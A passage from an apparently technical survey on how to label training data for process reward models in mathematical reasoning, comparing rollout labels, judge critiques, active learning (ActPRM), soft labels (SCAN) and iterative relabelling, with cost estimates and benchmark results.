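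The score for "no error" is the sum of log p_t^+ over all steps. Suppose the cosine solution consisted of only its first four steps, and the model assigned probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.70 to a plus sign after each one in turn. An error at step 3 then scores log 0.95 + log 0.90 + log 0.60 = −0.67, and "no error" scores −1.43. The other positions score −2.28 or lower, so step 3 is the most plausible label.

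The next stage puts N marked solutions one after another in a single input, so the model reads each solution with the previous marked ones as examples. If earlier labels put a minus after sign errors, the model should assign a higher probability to a minus after a similar error later. Labels that are consistent about what counts as an error therefore make each other more probable. The joint score S(j_1, …, j_N) is the average of the single scores, calculated in this shared context.

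Training adjusts a PRM, built on the same language model, so that the positions it proposes get high joint scores. For each solution n, the PRM gives a probability distribution over possible first errors, and training samples a position j_n from it. The objective is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[S(j_1,\dots,j_N)+\frac{\gamma}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}H_n\right]$$

where θ stands for the PRM's parameters and H_n is the entropy of its distribution for solution n. Entropy is high when the PRM spreads its probability over several positions. The second term, with weight γ, keeps it from settling on one position too early.

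The joint score can become very high when every solution in the batch has the same label, wherever the real errors are, because the language model picks up the pattern and predicts it. Relying on consistency alone is therefore risky. Gadetsky and colleagues had to add a correction for identical positions, but the labels in a batch could still share a subtler mistake, such as treating a false identity as true every time it appears.

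uPRM was trained on the solutions in PRM800K without the human labels. On ProcessBench, its reported accuracy at finding the first error is up to 15 points higher than the baseline's, with the largest gains on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The baseline uses the same base model and prompt, without further training, and chooses the position with the highest single-solution score. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of joint scoring and training. Comparing uPRM with a PRM trained on the single-solution score would show how much joint scoring contributes.

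uPRM is unsupervised in that it uses no labels, but a PRM trained on human labels helped select the solutions in PRM800K. How well uPRM would work on an ordinary sample of solutions remains unclear.

### Outside mathematics

Judge labels should be most valuable where a program can't check the answer. Even where it can, rollouts may work less well than in mathematics. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a completion model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time. After a completely wrong step, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts is right is still

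$$1-0.75^8\approx 0.90$$

The any-success rule would therefore pass about 90% of such steps. A judge that reads the step isn't affected by lucky guesses. Relative progress would also catch many of these errors, because a drop in the success rate from, say, 70% to 25% puts the step well below the threshold.

Votes and batch consistency need no reference answers, so both methods could label legal, medical or scientific reasoning. Rahman and colleagues expect theirs to extend to such fields with only more computing, but they tested it only on mathematics. Voting may work better in mathematics than in other fields, because a judge can often recalculate a doubtful step and catch its own mistake. If a step depends on a fact that the judge has learned wrongly, such as a drug's maximum dose, recalculating won't reveal the error, and 16 verifications are likely to repeat it. Checking the step against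 a reliable document would probably help more than adding votes.

Khalifa and colleagues measured how well PRMs trained on mathematics transfer to other subjects. On 86 graduate-level physics questions, choosing solutions with ThinkPRM was 8 points more accurate than choosing them with a conventional PRM trained on all of PRM800K, a difference of about seven questions. On 200 programming problems, ThinkPRM led by 4.5 points, or about nine problems. Qwen's released 7-billion-parameter PRM, whose training labels came from consensus filtering, also did poorly on the programming problems.

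All of these PRMs learned from mathematics alone, so that result doesn't show that judge labels work badly for code. It does suggest a PRM that writes out its reasoning transfers better than one that only returns a score. Testing the labels themselves would require having a judge label solutions in the new subject and comparing its verdicts with those of experts. LSR-Ben, the benchmark with human first-error labels for science and logic, would make this possible without training a PRM first.

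## Labelling cost and what to do with disagreements

Rollouts, critiques and votes are all model-generated text, so the number of generated tokens is a convenient measure of the compute needed for labelling. It is a rough measure, because a large model uses more compute per token than a small one.

### The cost of labelling one solution

Take a solution with eight steps of 60 tokens each, and assume that a rollout is as long as the part of the solution it replaces. A rollout from the end of step 1 then has 420 tokens to write, one from step 2 has 360, and one from step 8 has none. With eight rollouts per step, the total is

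$$8\times 60\times(7+6+\dots+1+0)=13{,}440\ \text{tokens}$$

A judge writes a single critique. An ordinary judge might need 1,000 tokens for it, about twice the length of the solution, though this is a guess. Duan and colleagues report that QwQ-32B, a reasoning judge, wrote an average of 1,920 tokens per critique for solutions of about nine steps and 625 tokens.

The last column of the table is the number of tokens times the model's number of parameters, a rough estimate of compute. It leaves out the compute used to read the prompt.

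| Labels for one solution | Generated tokens | Compute (first row = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight rollouts per step, 7B model | 13,440 | 1.0 |
| Eight rollouts per step, 72B model | 13,440 | 10.3 |
| One critique, ordinary 72B judge | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| One critique, 32B reasoning judge | 1,920 | 0.7 |
| 7B rollouts and a 72B critique | 14,440 | 1.8 |

The rollouts use 7 to 13 times as many tokens as a critique, but rollouts from a 7B model take only slightly more compute than a critique from a much larger judge. Zhang and colleagues used completion models the same size as the model that wrote the solution, so some of their rollouts came from 72B models and took far more compute.

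Consensus filtering requires both labels for each solution and then discards half or more of the solutions. In the smaller Qwen run, which kept 41%, labelling would have used about 35,000 tokens per remaining solution under these assumptions. A vote over 16 critiques, as in *ScalePRM*, would use about 31,000 tokens per solution if each critique were as long as QwQ-32B's, but it would keep nearly every solution.

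### Cheaper rollouts

Some of the rollout cost is avoidable. Under the any-success rule, the first success settles a step's hard label, and further rollouts from that step add nothing. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, the expected number needed, with a limit of eight, is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^8}{p}$$

This comes to 1.4 rollouts when p = 0.7 and 4.2 when p = 0.2. However, the rollouts have to run one after another or in small batches, which uses the hardware less efficiently.

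A pipeline can also test fewer steps. Ding and colleagues stop at the first step from which every rollout fails, since training ignores the steps after it. A binary search can find that step with even fewer tests. For a solution with eight steps and a wrong answer, it tests step 4 first. If any rollout from step 4 succeeds, the first failing step comes later. Otherwise, it is step 4 or earlier. Three tests are enough to find it, and they use 3,400 to 8,200 tokens in the example above. The search is reliable only if rollouts also fail from every step after the first failing one, and chance can break this pattern.

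Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, try to guess where the error is before testing. They measure the solving model's uncertainty at each step from the entropy of its token probabilities. They then test the steps in order of how sharply uncertainty rose, and mark the first one whose rollouts do worse than attempts from the start of the problem. On 1,500 solutions, this took 21.75 million generated tokens, against 36.44 million for binary search.

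The saving can make the labels less accurate, because this search finds the most uncertain error, which may not be the first. Rollouts tend to fail from any step after a real mistake. If the mistake is in step 3 and the uncertainty rises most at step 6, the test at step 6 will probably fail, and steps 3 to 5 will be labelled correct. Even so, a PRM trained on 40,000 solutions labelled this way scored 40.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 40.7 when the same solutions were labelled by binary search. When Han and colleagues placed the error at random, the score was 23.5.

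### What the published datasets cost

Duan and colleagues estimate the cost of three training sets from statistics on about a million solutions of their own. Let N be the number of labelled solutions, S the average number of steps (8.845), R the tokens in a solution (625) and C the tokens in a critique (1,920). They assume that an average rollout is half as long as a full solution, which gives these formulas:

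- Qwen's consensus filtering: N × (S × 8 × R/2 + C)
- AURORA: N × (4C + S)
- their own method, ActPRM: N × C

| Training set | Solutions labelled | Tokens per solution | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rollouts and judge | 860,000 | 24,000 | 20.7 billion (over 2^34) |
| AURORA | 690,000 | 7,700 | 5.3 billion (over 2^32) |
| ActPRM | 624,000 | 1,900 | 1.2 billion |

The first total is an inference, since Qwen's training data is not public. It is probably too low for the released models, because their pipeline started from at least 3 million solutions, and the same formula gives 72 billion tokens for that many.

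The AURORA total is no more certain. The formula is based on four critiques of QwQ-32B's length, but AURORA's judge was an ordinary model that answered three prompts several times each. The last term, for splitting solutions into steps, also counts steps instead of tokens, though correcting this would add only about 8%.

Duan and colleagues conclude that ActPRM needed 6% as many labelling tokens as Qwen and 20% as many as AURORA (their formulas give 23%). If all of Qwen's rollouts came from 7B models, ActPRM would have used about 15% of Qwen's labelling compute. That is still a large saving, but most of it comes from not using rollouts, which any judge-only pipeline also avoids.

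### Asking the judge only about uncertain solutions

The part of the saving specific to ActPRM comes from active learning, in which a model helps choose its own training data. Duan and colleagues train a PRM with one shared language model and many small output layers, called heads. Each head separately estimates the probability that a step is correct. The heads start from different random values, and a penalty in the loss keeps them near those values so they don't all become alike. Performance stopped improving at about 32 heads.

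Training then repeats the following procedure for each batch of unlabelled solutions:

1. The PRM scores every step, and a program calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the heads' scores.
2. The program finds the first step with a mean below 0.5, which is the PRM's predicted first error, and ignores the steps after it.
3. Two tests decide whether the PRM is uncertain about any of the remaining steps.
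4. QwQ-32B labels the uncertain solutions, and the program skips the others.
5. The PRM trains on the new labels and goes on to the next batch.

If E is the position of the predicted first error, the two tests are

$$\max(\mu_i,\,1-\mu_i)<\delta_{\text{pred}}\quad\text{for some } i\le E$$

$$\sigma_i>\delta_{\text{std}}\quad\text{for some } i\le E$$

A solution goes to the judge if its mean score is too far from both 0 and 1, or if the heads disagree too much, which can happen even when the mean is high. The best thresholds were 0.95 for the mean score and 0.005 for the disagreement.

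Suppose the heads' mean scores for the first three steps of the cosine solution are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.70. The third step meets the first condition, so QwQ-32B labels the solution. If later training lowers the third score to 0.02 and the heads agree closely, a similar solution no longer needs a label, because the PRM already confidently scores the false identity as wrong.

The method fails when the PRM is confident and wrong. If all the heads score the false identity at 0.99 and are equally confident about the other steps, the solution never reaches the judge. Adding heads offers limited protection because they share one language model and will tend to make the same errors.

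Screening itself takes little compute. Ding and colleagues measured speeds of 44 solutions per second for a 7B PRM on four GPUs and 0.5 per second for a 7B reasoning model that writes critiques. At those speeds, a million solutions would take the PRM about six hours and the reasoning model about 23 days.

### What ActPRM achieved

Duan and colleagues first tested the method on 100,000 solutions, each to a different problem from NuminaMath, a large public collection. QwQ-32B had labelled the entire pool, so they could compare training on selected labels with training on all of them. With half the labels, ActPRM reached a ProcessBench F1 of 67.3, which matched the score with all the labels and was 3.3 points higher than with a random half. With 62.5% of the labels, it reached 68.0. Using only one of the two tests gave worse results.

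They chose the thresholds by trying 12 combinations on ProcessBench itself, which favours the method somewhat. Most of the combinations still beat random selection at the same budget.

The score of 67.3 without any selection may matter more for cost than halving the number of labels. Zhang and colleagues started from the same base model and reached 46.5 with 860,000 judge labels, and 66.5 with 1.5 million solutions that passed the consensus filter. Duan and colleagues matched the 66.5 with 100,000 single verdicts from a better judge. The problems and solutions also differed, so the judge may not fully explain the result. Still, it suggests that spending on a stronger judge can improve the score more than spending on rollouts to check a weaker one.

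In a second experiment, the trained PRM screened 1,061,763 new solutions and sent 563,030 to QwQ-32B. That is 53%, although the paper's abstract gives the share kept as 60%. After further training on the new labels, the PRM scored 75.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 73.5 for Qwen's released 7B model. It was slightly worse than Qwen's model on GSM8K and 3.9 points better on OlympiadBench. Training Qwen's model on the same data raised its ProcessBench score to 76.0, but the labelling cost for that PRM also includes Qwen's original labels.

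A lead of 1.5 points is small, and QwQ-32B's own score of 81.6 as a judge could explain it without active learning. A controlled comparison gives better evidence for selection. Duan and colleagues trained on 256,000 solutions drawn from those ActPRM had selected, and separately on 256,000 from the whole pool, with the same judge labelling both sets. The selected data gave consistently better results. They report no training run on the full pool, so we don't know how much all the skipped solutions together would have added.

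### Agreement and uncertainty

Consensus filtering and ActPRM seem to conflict. Consensus filtering keeps solutions on which two labellers agree, which will often be easy, while ActPRM selects solutions on which the PRM is unsure, which will often be hard.

Consensus filtering and ActPRM can both help because they address different kinds of waste. Consensus filtering removes wrong labels, which harm training, but only after the pipeline has paid for them. ActPRM avoids paying for redundant labels, which would barely improve the PRM, but it accepts the judge's labels for the remaining data without checking them.

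ActPRM therefore depends more on the quality of its judge than random selection does. If the judge errs mostly on hard solutions, the selected data will have a higher share of wrong labels than the full pool. With QwQ-32B, the benefit of harder examples clearly outweighed any such increase. It might not with a judge as lenient as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which would miss errors in many of the selected solutions.

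A pipeline could combine the two by selecting uncertain solutions first and then checking the judge's labels. But a strict agreement filter might discard most of those solutions. Suppose the judge's labels match the rollout labels on 60% of solutions with confident PRM scores and 25% of those with uncertain scores. Of 1,000 solutions, 530 are uncertain and go to the judge, and only about 130 pass the filter. A vote among critiques would probably work better here because it keeps nearly all the solutions.

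### Keeping noisy labels and softening them

SCAN, a method from Ding and colleagues, keeps solutions with imprecise rollout labels instead of discarding them, and trains the PRM to rely less on those labels near the supposed error. They found that when a rollout label on an easy problem misses the real error, it usually marks a step slightly after that error, so the labels on the steps just before the marked one are doubtful.

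Let m_t again be the share of rollouts that succeed after step t, m_0 the share of attempts that succeed from the start, and e the first step from which all rollouts fail. The training target for step t is

$$\hat y_t=\begin{cases}\min(m_t/m_0,\,1) & \text{if } e-t\le 2\\[2pt] 1 & \text{for earlier steps}\end{cases}$$

In the consensus filtering example, solution E had 6, 5, 1 and 0 successful rollouts after its four steps. The rollout label placed the error at step 4, but the real error was in step 3. If the completion model solves the problem 75% of the time, the SCAN targets are 1, 0.83, 0.17 and 0. Ordinary hard labels would train the PRM to treat step 3 as correct, and consensus filtering would discard the solution. SCAN keeps the solution and gives step 3 a target close to 0.

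Dividing by m_0 corrects for the strength of the completion model. If a model solves a problem only 25% of the time, even a correct step would get an ordinary soft label of about 0.25, but the corrected target is 1. The correction can't help when all rollouts from a correct step fail, so SCAN runs rollouts only on problems with a high enough solve rate.

The resulting PRM, trained on 101,000 solutions labelled using a completion model of only 1.5 billion parameters, scored 56.8 on ProcessBench, about the same as one trained on PRM800K. Adding 97,000 solutions labelled by two other models raised the score to 59.1. Generating all the data took 374.5 GPU hours, about two days on a machine with eight GPUs.

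However, the PRM still shows the usual weakness of rollout labels on hard problems. On OlympiadBench, it passed only 47.8% of the flawless solutions, compared with 87.3% for the PRM trained on PRM800K, though it found more of the errors (44.2% against 35.7%).

Ding and colleagues also combined SCAN with consensus filtering, using QwQ-32B as the judge. With 100,000 samples, F1 was 52.5 when the filter used ordinary rollout labels and 60.8 when it used SCAN's, so cleaner rollout labels improve the filter as well. Duan and colleagues got a higher score, 67.3, from a similar number of QwQ-32B labels with no filter. SCAN's data covers far fewer problems, which could explain the difference, but the comparison provides no evidence that adding rollouts works better than using a strong judge alone.

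### Letting the PRM correct its labels

Xie and colleagues go further and let the PRM overwrite labels it disagrees with. They start with 128,000 solutions and eight rollouts per step. A judge first discounts rollouts that reach the right answer by correcting the step in question, as described earlier. The team then trains a PRM on the resulting labels and has it score the same steps again. If r_t is its score and y_t the current label, the new label is

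$$y_t^{\text{new}}=\begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } |r_t-y_t|>\delta\\ y_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They retrain on the new labels and repeat the process for three rounds, lowering δ from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1. If a step is labelled 0 because every rollout failed, but the PRM scores it at 0.9, its label becomes 0.9. This relies on the PRM averaging over similar steps, which can also make it better than its labeller.

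The ProcessBench F1 rose from 30.4 with ordinary rollout labels to 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after the three rounds. Based on the accuracies published beside it, the 44.3 should be about 47, in which case the judge's corrections would account for more of the gain.

The rounds of relabelling seem to have worked mostly by lowering the labels of wrong steps that rollouts had passed. On OlympiadBench, the share of errors the PRM found rose from 22.5% to 35.8%, while the share of flawless solutions it passed went from 61.2% to 60.5%. GSM8K and MATH show the same pattern. Xie and colleagues had expected relabelling mainly to fix the labels of correct steps that had been marked wrong, which should have led the PRM to pass many more flawless solutions.

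The method also relies on the doubtful assumption that few wrong labels remain after the judge's corrections. Xie and colleagues argue that a strong disagreement between the PRM and a label therefore probably means the label is wrong. But in their own test against human labels, with the same completion model and judge, 69.3% of the corrected step labels were right. With about three in ten labels still wrong, the PRM may have learned some of those errors and could spread them to steps with correct labels. The method still improved results on ProcessBench, so its net effect was positive, at least over three rounds.

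The method also takes a lot of compute, because the judge has to read the successful rollouts, and an eight-step solution can have up to 64 of them. The judge could instead check the solution itself many times with a similar amount of reading.

### Getting a second opinion

A stronger judge or a human expert can add information about a disputed solution that the PRM and the original labellers don't provide. ProcessBench and OPV-Bench used experts to settle such cases.

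For training data, adding a stronger judge takes relatively few extra tokens once the first labels exist. In the worked example, labelling 1,000 solutions with rollouts and an ordinary judge takes 14.4 million tokens. If the two disagree on 590 of them, a reasoning judge could review all 590 using another 1.1 million tokens, or 8% more. That might recover much of the data that consensus filtering discards. But a team with no labels yet could skip the rollouts and have the reasoning judge label all 1,000 solutions using 1.9 million tokens.

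Experts are too expensive for labelling at scale. Hard2Verify's annotators needed an average of 90 minutes per solution, and at that rate 590 solutions would take 885 hours. Experts are more useful for a small sample of the disagreements, or for the cases that a stronger judge can't settle.

The form of a disagreement also indicates who is likely to be right:

| Judge | Rollouts | Likely explanation |
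|---|---|---|
| No error, but the final answer is wrong | Some step | The judge missed an error |
| An earlier step | A later step or no error | Rollouts repaired the error, or the judge raised a false alarm |
| No error, and the final answer is right | Some step | The problem is hard for the completion model |
| A later step | An earlier step | Rollouts failed after a correct step, or the judge missed the first error |

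In the first case, the final answer contradicts the judge, so a second opinion is always worthwhile. In the third, a pipeline could reasonably keep the judge's label, although a lenient judge may have passed a flawed solution with a correct answer. The other two cases are ambiguous, and a second opinion could change the label either way.

Disputed solutions are harder than average, so a stronger judge will be less reliable on them than its benchmark scores suggest. The drop in judges' accuracy from ProcessBench to OPV-Bench supports this. Before adding a judge's second opinions to the training data, a team would need to compare some of them with expert labels on the disputed solutions.
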